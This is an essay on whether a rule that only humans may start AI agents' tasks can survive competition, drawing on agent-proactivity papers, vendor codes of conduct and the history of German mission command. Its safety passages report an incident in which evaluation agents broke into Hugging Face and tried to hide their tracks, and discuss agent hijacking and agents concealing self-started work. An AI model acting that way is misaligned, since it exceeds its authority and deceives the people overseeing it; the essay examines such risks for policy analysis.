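# Will restricting AI agents from initiating their own tasks survive competitive pressure?

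## What it means for an AI agent to start its own task

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, whereas a chatbot only answers messages. Most current agents combine a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) with a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions. The harness lets an agent search files, run code, send email or move money. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as software systems "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning that they work out their own steps in surroundings that do not always behave as expected.

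Such programs raise the question of who decides that a piece of work should begin, which hardly arose with older software. That decision is called task origination, and it is separate from deciding how to do the work. One proposed safety rule, human-only origination, lets an agent work only on tasks a human has started, however much freedom it has in doing them. But the companies that build agents compete, and so do the businesses that use them. If an agent that finds its own work is worth more than one that waits to be given it, companies that drop the rule gain an advantage over those that keep it, at least until something goes wrong.

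### Three decisions and a ladder

A small design studio, for example, might have a customer who is three weeks late paying a €4,000 invoice, and an agent with access to its accounts and email. Someone or something first has to decide that the invoice is now worth chasing, which is origination. The next decision is how to chase it, including whether to email or phone, what tone to use, and whom to contact. Once an email is written, the last decision is whether to send it.

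These decisions can be made separately, though people tend to group them under the word "autonomy". The studio's owner might order the agent to chase the invoice, let it choose the method, and put an approval gate before the email is sent, where the agent must stop until a human agrees to the next action. Or the owner might let the agent decide on its own to chase the invoice and keep the same gate. The customer gets the same email after the same click in both cases, but only in the first did a person decide that the invoice needed chasing before the agent started work.

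The possible arrangements form a ladder, with the human's share in origination shrinking from the top row to the bottom.

| Arrangement | What happens with the invoice | Who decides that work begins |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered steps | The owner tells the agent to find the invoice, then to draft a reminder, then to send it | The owner, at every step |
| Assigned task | The owner says "get this invoice paid"; the agent checks the bank account, looks up the right contact, writes and follows up | The owner, once |
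| Schedule or trigger | The owner sets a rule: every Monday, remind any customer more than 14 days late | The owner, in advance |
| Proposal | The agent notices the unpaid invoice and asks whether to chase it; the owner agrees | The owner, at the agent's suggestion |
| Standing instruction | The owner once said "keep our cash flow healthy"; the agent finds the invoice, judges that it needs attention and starts | The agent, under a general order |
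| Own aims | Nobody asked the agent to look for business; it concludes that the studio depends too much on this customer and starts courting others | The agent |

An agent still makes choices while carrying out an assigned task. Looking up the contact is a subtask, a step the agent sets itself to complete a task that someone gave it, and the human-only origination rule allows subtasks. The rule also allows proposals, since the owner approves them before the agent starts chasing. It clearly forbids an agent from acting on its own aims. The boundary between what is allowed and what is forbidden therefore falls somewhere between proposals and standing instructions, and it is unclear for standing instructions.

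A standing instruction is a general order that someone gives in advance and the agent later applies to cases nobody named. The Monday reminder is one. It looks harmless because the agent can check a calendar to see whether an invoice is 14 days late, without using any judgment. But the owner can gradually loosen the wording from "more than 14 days late" to "seriously late", then "late enough to worry about", then "whatever our cash flow needs". A human wrote every version, but by the last one the agent is choosing what to start, and no single change in wording marks when it took over that choice.

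A company could therefore follow the rule literally and still defeat its purpose by giving the agent one broad instruction. Assigned tasks have the same problem, because if "get this invoice paid" is broad enough, it covers hiring a debt collector. Any usable version of the rule must limit how broad an instruction can be. One workable test is whether the person who gave the order could have described, at the time, which cases would set the agent to work. The Monday reminder passes and "keep our cash flow healthy" fails, though many real instructions would be somewhere in between. Even proposals involve some work that nobody ordered, because the agent must search the accounts before it can suggest chasing the invoice.

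### How researchers define proactive behavior

Aristotle, in a passage that Mitchell and colleagues quote, imagined instruments that would do their own work "at the word of command or by intelligent anticipation". A proactive agent works by anticipation, acting or proposing action without a specific request. In two papers from September 2026, people who would like agents to be more proactive try to define this behavior precisely.

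*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behavior that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". It divides proactivity along several dimensions, including activation trigger and intervention depth. The activation trigger is whatever prompts the agent to look for useful work: a request the user has already made, an outside event, or the agent's own periodic review. Intervention depth is how far the agent goes before a human steps in. It may prepare material without showing it, suggest something for review, or execute without further confirmation. An agent could therefore start a job by itself and still go no further than a draft, which is roughly the proposal arrangement with more of the work done beforehand.

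In their formal model, starting a new task is an ordinary action, chosen in the same way as any other. At each step, the agent condenses its context $c$ (past exchanges, files, what it has recorded of the user's habits) into a summary of the situation, $s$. Its policy then gives every available action $a$ a probability, $P(a \mid s, c)$, and the agent samples its next action from those probabilities. Whatever follows, including the user's feedback, is added to the context for the next step. The available actions include starting work, continuing it, deferring it, presenting a result and doing nothing. To impose a human-only rule, a developer would have to remove the option of starting work or make it depend on a human request, most naturally in the harness, which handles permissions. The rule would therefore be fairly easy to add or remove.

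*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, starts from what it calls the activation problem, which is whether anything should be done now and, if so, when and in what mode. The modes include asking, waiting and deliberately holding back. In Ferreira's account, most present agents are reactive, meaning that they act when something outside them prompts them, such as a request, a command, a schedule or a tool's output. A proactive agent weighs what it observes against its standing commitments and decides whether a new stretch of activity is worthwhile, "without requiring a contemporaneous instruction".

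Ferreira then adds governance, which is separate from what prompts an agent to act. Behavior is governed when it falls under a mandate, an authorization that sets out what the agent may do on someone's behalf and that this person can revoke. Both commanded behavior, such as a coding agent finishing a job for a developer, and proactive behavior can be governed. In the studio, the Monday reminder is commanded. Chasing the invoice under "keep our cash flow healthy" is proactive and governed. Courting new customers is also proactive, but it falls outside anything the owner authorized.

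The two papers define proactive behavior differently. If a bank notice about a bounced payment prompts an agent to act, Oh and colleagues can count the action as proactive because nobody asked for it. Ferreira would call it reactive unless the agent weighed the notice against some commitment before responding. A mandate is a weaker restriction than human-only origination because it limits what an agent may start, while human-only origination forbids the agent to start anything. Ferreira also points out that when agents pass work to one another, the agent that hands out a subtask may differ from the principal, the person or organization the work is for. Enforcing a human-only rule would therefore require tracing the chain of delegation back to a person.

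### What the written rules contain

The best-known argument for a hard limit on agents concerns the code they can write and run, rather than who starts their tasks. Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI platform Hugging Face, hold that risks to people grow as users cede control, and that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Their scale of agent levels runs from a model with no influence on a program's flow, through models that choose which tools to use and when to continue, up to one that creates and runs new code. Even at the highest level, their sample code takes a user's request as its input, so an agent could be fully autonomous in their sense while working only on tasks that humans start. A very simple agent near the bottom of the scale could still break the rule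 against starting its own tasks if it had a vague standing instruction. Mitchell and colleagues list proactivity as one of the ways in which agents vary, but they don't base their limit on it.

Among companies, Microsoft has come closest to writing down a limit on self-started work. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* explicitly rejects an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". In September 2026 the company opened a six-week consultation on a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own MAI family of models. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). A more relevant clause requires autonomous work to have an agreed stopping condition, beyond which a model "may not continue or restart without renewed authorisation", as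 Hennis paraphrases it in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (2026).

That clause is only half of a rule that only humans may start tasks, because it governs when work ends and who may restart it, but not who may begin it. Once the studio's agent has sent the agreed reminders, it must stop, and it may not reopen the case a month later on its own judgment. Under another clause, web pages, file contents, tool outputs and messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default, so the agent may treat an email that reads "please refund this invoice" as information but not as an assignment.

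So far this is only a plan. According to Hennis, the draft covers Microsoft's own models but not the other models the company hosts, Microsoft does not yet train on it, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters in an interview carried by BNN Bloomberg that the company would use the code in training after the consultation.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company made faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. Instructions are usually the best guide to what people value. On this view, an instruction is evidence of what somebody wants, but there can be good evidence without one. The studio's owner obviously wants the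 €4,000, but faithfulness to intent alone cannot settle whether this entitles a model to pursue the money unasked.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude is the most famous document of the kind. BNN Bloomberg contrasts it with Microsoft's draft on the question of AI consciousness and moral status. Anthropic calls itself "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status, while Microsoft asserts that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects any idea of rights for it. This difference matters at most for the bottom of the ladder, since only a company that leaves the question open has a conceivable reason to let a model have aims of its own someday. Neither view determines who may decide to start a routine task such as chasing an invoice.

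### The case for the rule and the case against it

The safety case begins with attention. A person who orders a task knows that it exists, has some idea of what the result should look like and has a reason to check it. Nobody is waiting for the result of a task that an agent gave itself. People can also start only so many tasks in a day, which limits how far one bad judgment spreads, whereas an agent free to start its own work could annoy every customer in the ledger overnight. (A badly written trigger could do that too, but at least somebody can read the trigger.)

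Letting agents start their own tasks also raises security concerns. Mitchell and colleagues warn of hijacking, in which a malicious outsider instructs an agent to send out confidential information. An agent that looks for its own work decides what to do based on what it reads, so anyone who can write to it has a chance to prompt a task. To anticipate what a user needs, an agent must also monitor the user. Oh and colleagues propose a design that keeps an updated model of the user's goals, attention, preferences and trust. Ferreira, who favors proactive assistants, concedes that constant presence without an explicit mandate can drift toward "unbounded autonomy, intrusion, or surveillance".

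Perhaps the rule's greatest advantage is that an auditor can check compliance by asking which human started the task. If there is no answer, the agent has broken the rule, and no one needs to work out its reasons. This would matter most with an agent that had acquired its own aims, since it would have to either start work nobody ordered or hide that work inside an assigned task.

A rule that only people may start tasks has a real weakness if it doesn't limit how broad subtasks can be. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks, which Suleyman called "a warning shot" in the interview with BNN Bloomberg. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation that people had started, and the break-in grew out of it, so such a rule would arguably have allowed every step. Critics can fairly say that the rule restricts the wrong decision,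 and that controls on dangerous actions (payments, deletions, access to outside systems) would prevent more harm than restricting who can start a task.

They can also say that the rule wastes much of what agents are good for. The studio's owner may have forgotten the invoice, and a person who has forgotten something cannot order an agent to deal with it. Oh and colleagues make a more general argument about idle computing power. While its user is asleep or busy, an agent could run the missing experiments for a research paper or prepare a new flight booking for approval in the morning, and neither task needs a better model. This adds to the competitive pressure on the rule, because a company can get the benefit by granting a permission, without having to invent anything first.

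Their results support initiative less strongly than their argument does. They tested 23 combinations of model and harness in simulations covering seven to ten days, and even the strongest agents had particular trouble putting off work that competed with the user's own. More capable agents are not reliably better at judging when to act. Skill at the work correlated only weakly with good timing (0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match) and with going as far as the user wanted and no further (0.34).

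They also put scenarios to 30 people. Participants often rejected help that got in the way of what they were doing, but accepted work the agent did during their off hours, even when it needed correcting. Their trust dropped sharply if the agent even once took more or less initiative than they wanted, even if the outcome was correct, and later good behavior did not always restore it. This is thin evidence about a market, but it suggests that customers may care less about who starts a job than about how far the agent takes it unasked. If so, a good part of the commercial value comes from agents that prepare and propose work, and a rule that allows some preparation no one requested could let a company keep much of that value.

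A last objection is that human origination can become a formality. If an agent sends its owner sixty proposals a day, the owner will soon approve them without reading them. Hennis makes a related point about the gap between stated and exercised oversight, which no vendor document can close. The rule requires the most attention where agents are most active, which is also where owners will be most tempted to replace sixty approvals with one broad standing instruction.

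### Why armies are a useful comparison

Armies have long faced a version of this choice. In centralized command, superiors prescribe actions in detail and subordinates wait for orders. In mission command, which owes much to German practice, superiors state the aim and its purpose, and subordinates choose the means. The stated purpose, called the commander's intent, lets subordinates act when the order no longer fits. For example, a lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross the river may leave it to stop the enemy at a ford upstream. This authority to act without a specific order, or against one, when the situation calls for it is called delegated initiative. The lieutenant has started a task nobody assigned, but under something very like a standing instruction.

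Armies let subordinates act without waiting for orders to gain tempo, the rate at which one side completes cycles of observing, deciding and acting, relative to its opponent. They worried that subordinates would start fights their superiors did not want. For the gravest powers, such as the use of nuclear weapons, commanders have sometimes used predelegation, which means authorizing subordinates in advance to use a reserved power under stated conditions. Those conditions are a trigger in the sense of the invoice ladder. The military record is valuable because armies had strong reasons to get the balance right, since an opponent could punish both slowness and recklessness, and because they loosened control in some periods and tightened it in others. The comparison is limited because junior officers differ from software, for instance in that an officer can die of a bad decision. But a company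 deciding whether its agents can wait for orders without falling too far behind competitors faces a question that general staffs have had to answer in wartime.

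## How armies delegate initiative

*Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2013) begins with two scenes from the Battle of Jena in October 1806. Prussian infantry came up in time to help, then halted within range of French skirmishers to form a line as if on parade. On the French side, Marshal Ney pushed his troops into the front without orders and got so far ahead that neighboring units had to fight their way up to him. The paper starts there because Napoleon's victories at Jena and Auerstedt let reformers rebuild the Prussian army. Over the following century, that army moved unevenly from centralized command toward delegated initiative. This approach, called Auftragstaktik and usually translated as "mission command", later became a model for many other armies.

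### From Jena to Moltke's instructions

Armies had become too large for one person to direct. Frederick the Great never commanded more than about 60,000 men in a battle and could hope to control them from a hilltop. The mass armies that followed the French Revolution had to march on separate roads and live off the land, so no commander could see the whole force. As rifles and artillery improved, soldiers also had to spread out on the battlefield, which weakened their officers' control.

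After Prussia's defeat at Jena, Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau built up a corps of highly trained staff officers. The drill regulations of 1812 already recognized that a skirmisher was mostly on his own and needed judgment as well as good aim. The 1847 regulations were a step back, almost twice as long and more mechanical. In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, Stahel dates the real beginning of delegation to 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia and issued an order against superiors who intervened too early in their subordinates' work. One of his complaints was that such meddling took the joy out of military service.

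Helmuth von Moltke, who became head of the General Staff in 1857, gave the idea its classic form in the 1869 *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders*. Junior staff officers drafted the text, and Moltke heavily edited parts of it, including the chapter on command. The *Instructions* advised commanders to order no more than was absolutely necessary and to avoid planning beyond what they could foresee. The highest headquarters should issue the shortest and most general orders, and each level below should add only the detail it needed. Officers would often have no orders, and then they had to act on their own understanding of what their superior wanted.

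### The method, step by step

A good order stated an aim. In *The Art of Command*, which appears in English in The Tactical Notebook, the early twentieth-century German military writer Spohn imagines a regiment attacking with two battalions in front and a third behind. Its commander sees a threat on the left and should say only that the third battalion will cover the left flank. If he adds that it should occupy Cherry Hill, the order may suit that moment perfectly, but once the regiment moves forward, holding the hill no longer protects anything and he has to send a new order. Spohn's rule, according to The Tactical Notebook's *Commander's Intent*, was to write every order as if a messenger carrying a correction would never arrive.

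The subordinate then had to work out what the aim required of him. In another of Spohn's examples, also printed in The Tactical Notebook, a battalion commander sends an extra company into the firing line and tells its captain only that the regiment will attack. The captain knows that the regiment must first win the exchange of fire, so he can choose the position and how many rifles to bring forward. An order to drive the line forward would remove those choices, and might be impossible to carry out if the enemy's fire grew heavier. Nelsen (1987), in *Auftragstaktik*, calls the commander's intent the most important part of an order, because it connected the separate tasks and described the result they should produce together.

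A harder case than choosing the means arises when the task itself stops making sense. Modern German doctrine calls this a fundamental change in the situation. Sonnenberger describes the test as whether the commander would have given the same mission if he had known how things would develop. The subordinate may depart from the mission only if the answer is no and he cannot reach his superior or wait for a decision. An earlier version of the test, in the drill regulations of 1906, applied where the superior could not have seen the circumstances well enough or where events had made the order obsolete.

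Under the 1906 regulations, officers in those cases had to change the order or not carry it out, and leaders at every level were to treat failing to act as worse than choosing the wrong action. An officer at the front therefore could not protect himself by waiting, because he might have to answer for not starting a task that nobody had assigned him. The regulations also included a warning against officers who thought they knew better than everyone else.

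The 1906 text required an officer who departed from an order to report this to his superior, and it left him fully responsible. According to Nelsen, he had to get approval beforehand if he could, and otherwise had to justify himself later. The report also had a practical purpose, since a superior who did not know that a battalion had moved would go on planning as if it had not.

Last came the judgment of superiors, which taught other officers how much freedom they really had. The General Staff's official histories are revealing here. Before the battle of Königgrätz in 1866, the Prussian general von Bonin had permission to assemble his corps and advance before his direct superior's orders arrived. He chose to wait for them, and his leading troops reached the fighting only at half past four in the afternoon. Constantin von Alvensleben of the Guards had just been under orders to take up a defensive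 position. He marched toward the battle anyway, when the commander of a neighboring division asked for help, and brought relief during a crisis around noon. The official account held him up as an example, and he received Prussia's highest decoration for bravery. (Sonnenberger, a German lieutenant colonel, mentions that Alvensleben is one of his ancestors.)

A failed attack in the 1864 war against Denmark is a better test, because success is easy to forgive. Prince Friedrich Karl had orders to secure a narrow strip of land. He reached it by nine in the morning, went on to attack the river crossing at Missunde earlier than planned, and failed to take it, with fewer than 200 casualties. Moltke had written beforehand that a crossing there would be very difficult. The General Staff still praised the prince's decision for its "correct appreciation of conditions" and enterprising spirit. The prince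 may have been easier to forgive because he belonged to the royal family. The General Staff also picked its cases to teach boldness, so they are better evidence of what the army wanted from its officers than of how it usually treated them.

The method's weak point is that an officer had to decide before anyone could know whether he was right. Sonnenberger looked for criteria that would distinguish proper initiative from destructive disobedience in advance. For senior commanders he found only one lasting rule, that success justified everything. He thinks the problem was less serious at lower levels, where officers had less freedom, but he admits that nobody knows how many misjudgments there were for each famous story of initiative.

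### What the method depended on

A superior could give a short order only if he could guess how the recipient would understand it. German officers learned to do this by working through problems together on maps, sand tables and walks over real terrain. Nelsen stresses that these exercises had no approved solution. The instructor asked what the student had considered, whether his decision followed from it and whether it had a reasonable chance of working, and took care not to humiliate him in public. Over time, instructor and student learned how each other thought. Officers across the army also had material in common, such as the tactical problems from 1858 to 1882 that the General Staff published with maps as *Moltke's Tactical Problems*.

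Shared doctrine let separate units cooperate without constant messages. Officers used military terms precisely and approached attack, defense and other operations in similar ways, so they could predict roughly what a neighboring unit would do. Commanders who heard fighting were generally expected to march toward it, which made Alvensleben's decision less risky because others were likely to come.

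General staff officers provided much of this common thinking at the higher levels. The army selected them for advanced study at its war academy and then moved them through many different posts. It expected more of them than accurate paperwork. Stahel repeats a story Friedrich Karl told about a general who rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order. The general reminded him that the king had given him his rank so that he would know when to disobey.

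The drill regulations of 1888 had one part on drill and parade and another on battle. An officer who broke the drill rules faced punishment, but if he misunderstood the principles of battle, his superiors were to correct him by instruction. In the foreword, Wilhelm II threatened forced retirement for anyone who restricted the freedom that the regulations deliberately left open. The threat was aimed at superiors who were too controlling and might otherwise have gradually taken that freedom back by adding precautions.

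Superiors still supervised, however. In Nelsen's account, they stayed close to the front, visited subordinates often, stepped in when something was clearly unsound, and changed tasks or even their own intent as they saw fit. Nelsen, a U.S. Army major arguing for decentralized command, relied on German regulations and the writings of former German officers, so his account describes the method working as its supporters intended.

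### The quarrel over fixed drill

The 1888 regulations followed a long dispute. One side, the "normal-tacticians" led by Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, wanted binding, standardized procedures for combat. They accepted that modern fire scattered soldiers, but concluded that scattered soldiers needed tighter rules. Infantry attacks had become complicated, with many units having to direct their fire at the right place and time. If each junior leader improvised, the attack might lose its force. The normal-tacticians also worried about discipline, because the army was asking officers both to obey and to judge when not to.

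Sigismund von Schlichting drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. *The Auftragstaktik Problem* summarizes his position that firing lines were becoming so thin that company officers could hardly control their own men, which made delegated command necessary. Detailed orders would then not match the fighting on the ground.

Schlichting's side prevailed in the 1888 regulations. Under them, a battalion commander gave missions to his companies and intervened directly in their platoons only when an obvious mistake threatened to take the battle in the wrong direction. But Stahel reports that the argument continued in print for years, and that the new approach did not prevail in theory until the 1906 regulations. The normal-tacticians were right that independence could be misused. Even its advocates, including Schlichting, warned against making it an absolute law, and by the Second World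 War some senior German officers were using it to pursue their own plans.

### Assault tactics and the limits of freedom, 1914–1918

Trench warfare on the Western Front gave the German army a new reason to delegate decisions to commanders at the front. Fritz von Lossberg, a staff officer, calculated that in battle a message between the front line and divisional headquarters took eight to ten hours each way. A general's reply to news of an attack therefore came too late to be of use. The defensive doctrine of the winter of 1916–17 let the battalion commander at the front decide for himself whether to withdraw from the outermost positions or counterattack. Reinforcements came under his command even if their own commander outranked him.

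A year later the army applied similar thinking to the attack. Small groups of assault troops, or storm troopers, would push deep into the enemy's defenses, going around strongpoints and leaving them for later units. Headquarters planned the start of an attack in detail and kept control of the artillery. Once the infantry had broken in, its leaders had wide freedom, and success depended on their finding the next gap without asking.

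Boff (2018), in *Don't Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, argues that German mission command may have worked for platoon and company commanders but was a fiction at the level of divisions and above. At the start of the war, supreme headquarters alternated between trying to control commanders centrally and leaving them to themselves. Erich von Falkenhayn, insecure in his position, then tightened central control. Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff delegated more when they took over in August 1916, but within months Ludendorff was centralizing again, and eventually he was telling frontline divisions where to put individual anti-tank batteries.

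Drawing on archival evidence, Cowan (2019), in *The Introduction of New German Defensive Tactics in 1916-1917*, finds that the high command's wish for more control from above helped to shape the new defensive doctrine, and that units applied it less evenly than the army's reputation suggests. Instructing battalion commanders to decide for themselves could thus be a means of central control, since headquarters was prescribing how everyone should fight. Boff argues more broadly that the army believed it was delegating when it often was not, which left commanders unsure where their authority ended.

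### Hitler's return to detailed control

Between the wars, German army manuals put more emphasis on initiative. The 1933 manual *Truppenführung* ("troop leadership") required independent thought and action from the youngest soldier upward. It also restored a 1906 warning, omitted from the 1921 manual, that autonomy must not become arbitrariness. It allowed the commander on the spot to break off a fight that had no prospect of success.

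On December 16, 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union in crisis, Hitler forbade any retreat and threatened offenders with court-martial. General Heinz Guderian replied that he would file the order and not pass it on to his units, and he lost his command on December 26. Erich Hoepner withdrew his troops and was soon out of the military. Sonnenberger cautions against reading such cases as resistance to Hitler. These men served the Nazi government, some out of conviction, and objected to losing their troops for nothing.

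Hans Graf von Sponeck's case tested almost every step of the method. His troops were guarding the eastern end of Crimea when Soviet forces landed there in late December. He twice asked his superior, Erich von Manstein, for permission to pull back, and Manstein refused both times. On December 29 the Soviets made another large landing that threatened to cut him off. Sponeck ordered a withdrawal and reported it. Manstein ordered him to stop, but the message did not get through. Manstein later alleged that Sponeck had broken radio contact on purpose, while Sponeck's operations officer blamed the weather, a lost telephone exchange and a shortage of equipment.

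At Sponeck's trial, his lawyer effectively applied the old test by asking what the situation had been when Manstein refused, how it had changed by the time Sponeck acted, and whether Sponeck could assume his decision fitted Manstein's overall plan. Hermann Göring presided over the tribunal, which sentenced Sponeck to death. Hitler reduced the sentence to six years in prison, but Heinrich Himmler had Sponeck killed in 1944. Sonnenberger considers the withdrawal militarily sound and the trial a political warning to other generals.

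The General Staff had praised a prince for an unauthorized attack at Missunde that failed, whereas Sponeck received a death sentence for a withdrawal that many soldiers would have thought correct. *Truppenführung* still described a commander's freedom to break contact, but an officer deciding whether to use it now had to consider what had happened to Sponeck. Some officers still acted on their own judgment. Others obeyed orders, most famously Friedrich Paulus, who did not attempt a breakout when his army was surrounded at Stalingrad.

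### A label with a disputed history

Nelsen calls "Auftragstaktik" an artificial construct that came into general use only after 1945, when former German generals applied it to parts of their army's past. Stahel finds the word in German military publications of the 1890s, alongside rival terms such as *Auftragsverfahren* ("task system"). Both accounts can be right if the word began in a dispute among specialists and became a general label half a century later. German officers may therefore not have known a single, settled system by that name. The generals who popularized the term were also describing their own careers, which is a good reason to check the label against the records.

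The idea of Auftragstaktik is certainly older than the term's fame. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2023) identifies a book by the Russian general Karl Woide, from the end of the nineteenth century, as the first devoted entirely to the idea. Historians disagree about how old it is. Robert Citino presents it as an unbroken tradition going back to the seventeenth century. But Stephan Leistenschneider, whose study of its origins Stahel regards as the leading work, found that it was an innovation many officers resisted.

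Marco Sigg examined practice up to 1945, including three German divisions in the Second World War. As Stahel reports, Sigg found surprisingly little independent action at the lower levels, where radio and commanders who led from the front allowed close supervision. A German training document from 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 percent. Higher commanders often went well beyond their orders, out of ambition and rivalry as well as military judgment. Sigg's divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942–43, so the pattern may not hold for attacks. Boff describes almost the reverse for 1914–1918, when junior leaders had freedom to act but generals often did not.

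Gross (2012) likewise concludes in *Development of Operational Thinking in the German Army* that the method did not work quite as its supporters imagine. Claims about what a particular level of command could do at a particular time are safer than claims about how "the German army" delegated.

### Where the method sits on the ladder

The invoice ladder fits this case, with the superior as the owner and the subordinate as the agent. The German rules placed the subordinate on different rungs depending on what had changed and whether there was time to ask.

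| Situation | What the subordinate could do | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| The mission still makes sense | Choose how to carry it out | Assigned task |
| The enemy enters a battalion's sector (1916–17 doctrine) | Counterattack without asking | Schedule or trigger |
| The mission no longer fits, and there is time to ask | Recommend a change and wait for approval | Proposal |
| The mission no longer fits, and there is no time to ask | Start a different task that serves the intent, then report | Standing instruction |
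| An unforeseen chance, or a unit facing pointless destruction, falls outside the intent | Act at his own risk, with no clear written rule | Between standing instruction and own aims |

The fourth row describes the central part of the method, which a rule that only superiors may originate tasks would have forbidden. It also fails the test suggested earlier for standing instructions, because German doctrine delegated precisely the cases that superiors could not describe in advance. Instead of following a list, subordinates were to ask what their superior would have wanted, then report what they had done and be judged on it.

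Some decisions stayed at the top. Superiors set the intent, and the 1933 manual barred them from leaving decisions that were their responsibility to subordinates. In 1870, when several Prussian armies were advancing side by side, Moltke's headquarters assigned their roads and replaced general directives with direct orders, because no single army commander could coordinate the others. None of the regulations Sonnenberger quotes lets a subordinate choose the aims of the war. A captain could decide to attack a different hill with his company, but the king and his government decided whether Prussia should be fighting Austria.

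That division was less clear in practice. Boff notes that by 1918 Ludendorff had political and economic responsibilities as well as military ones. Subordinates could also get around the limits when their orders were worded broadly. Stahel describes senior officers in the Second World War who followed their own operational preferences and claimed to be carrying out an order "to destroy the enemy", an instruction so broad that almost any attack could count as obeying it.

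## How much speed delegation buys

German officers could start tasks that nobody had assigned because asking first might take longer than the task itself. The benefit of delegation is therefore time saved, which is measurable in principle. The military record and recent studies of AI at work both suggest that delegation saves a lot of time when the work is quick and nobody has to check the result, but much less when the work is slow or a person must review it.

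### What it costs to wait for orders

A subordinate who needs permission has to describe the situation, then wait for the message to arrive, the superior to decide, and the answer to come back. Lossberg calculated that a battalion commander on the Western Front who asked permission to counterattack would have waited 16 to 20 hours for an answer, even if the general decided instantly. If the situation changed in the meantime, he had to start again.

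Radio shortened the journey, but a second delay remains, because one superior serves many subordinates. Suppose an officer needs five minutes on average to settle a request, and so could handle 12 an hour if they arrived at even intervals. In practice requests bunch together and some are harder than others. The simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and varying decision times, gives the average time from request to answer as

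$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of requests the officer can handle in an hour and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive. With six requests an hour, each subordinate waits ten minutes. With nine it is 20 minutes, and with eleven it is a full hour, although the officer still spends only five minutes on each. At 12 or more the queue grows without limit. Battle is worse than the model, since a surprise sends many subordinates to the same superior at the same moment.

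Delegation saves time both for subordinates who may act alone, because they don't wait for approval, and for those who still have to ask, because fewer requests are ahead of theirs. Lythgoe (2020), in *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, attributes the German army's faster tactical decisions to company and battalion officers being able to act without first seeking permission. Lythgoe, a U.S. Army officer and instructor, also doubts that better communications eliminate the delay. Armies have repeatedly tried to give senior commanders a live picture of the battle so that they can decide quickly, but he thinks these efforts mostly failed, partly because headquarters came to demand enormous amounts of information from junior commanders.

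### Boyd's cycle

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, made the most influential case for speed. He described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often called the OODA loop. Orienting means using training, experience and expectations to make sense of what one sees. He argued that the side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the previous change. The opponent then responds to a situation that no longer exists, and its mistakes accumulate.

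On this account, only relative speed matters. An army that halves its decision cycle gains no advantage if the enemy does the same. For the same reason, when one company lets its AI agents start their own tasks, its competitors face pressure to allow it too.

Boyd drew heavily on air combat over Korea. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could outclimb the American F-86, yet the F-86 pilots usually won. Boyd thought they won because they could see more from the cockpit and switch faster from one maneuver to another. But many of them were also better trained than the pilots they fought, so the record doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

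The main objection to Boyd is that an army does not work like a single pilot. Jim Storr, a British officer and military writer, has argued that large forces observe, decide and act continuously, with different parts at different stages, rather than going round a loop. Much of their time goes into moving troops, fuel and ammunition, and changing who decides will not shorten that. Acting quickly on a wrong picture is also no advantage, and Boyd would have agreed, since he considered orientation the most important step. Delay is still harmful, but anyone who credits a victory to fast decisions has to show that slow decisions had been holding the force back.

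### Sedan, May 1940

Guderian's corps of three armored divisions extensively planned and rehearsed the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan before the campaign, although the crossing is a favorite example of initiative. When the corps reached the river on May 12, Guderian's chief of staff issued a detailed order, and the 1st Panzer Division's own order included a table for coordinating its fire.

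The attack began the next afternoon. In Lythgoe's account, the 1st Panzer Division broke several kilometers into the French rear, while the French 55th Infantry Division held up the German divisions on either side. That night the 1st's commander, Friedrich Kirchner, pushed on without orders. He had good reason to think Guderian would approve, because Guderian wanted armored units that had broken through to have a green light "to the very end of the road".

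Kirchner gained a night's advance but put his division in danger. By morning it held a narrow strip of ground with little more than an infantry brigade and no tanks, and the French had assembled infantry and armor to attack it. Guderian, who had crossed the river, raced back to the bridges and had his staff rush a tank regiment across. The German tanks narrowly beat the French to a ridge near Bulson and stopped the counterattack from there.

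Both Kirchner's decision and Guderian's rescue were fast, but only the first was an act of delegated initiative. It is hard to say how much time Kirchner saved. His superior was unusually close to the front, so asking might have taken an hour or less, and there is no comparison case in which he waited. Lythgoe picked Sedan to correct officers who admire initiative and forget the planning, so he had reason to stress the planning. Still, the order of events counts against a simple argument that delegation saves time. Acting quickly at one level created an emergency at the next, and the corps survived it because someone with authority over all three divisions could redirect tanks.

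### Dupuy's scores

A single battle cannot show how much better an army fought on average. Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel, tried to measure this for the German army in his book *A Genius for War* (1977), using 78 engagements from 1943 and 1944 against American and British forces, most of them in Italy. For each, he estimated both sides' combat power from their numbers and weapons, adjusted for terrain, weather, air support and whether a side was defending. He then scored the actual result by ground gained, casualties and success in the mission. The comparison gave a measure of effectiveness:

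$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{ratio of actual results}}{\text{ratio of estimated combat power}}$$

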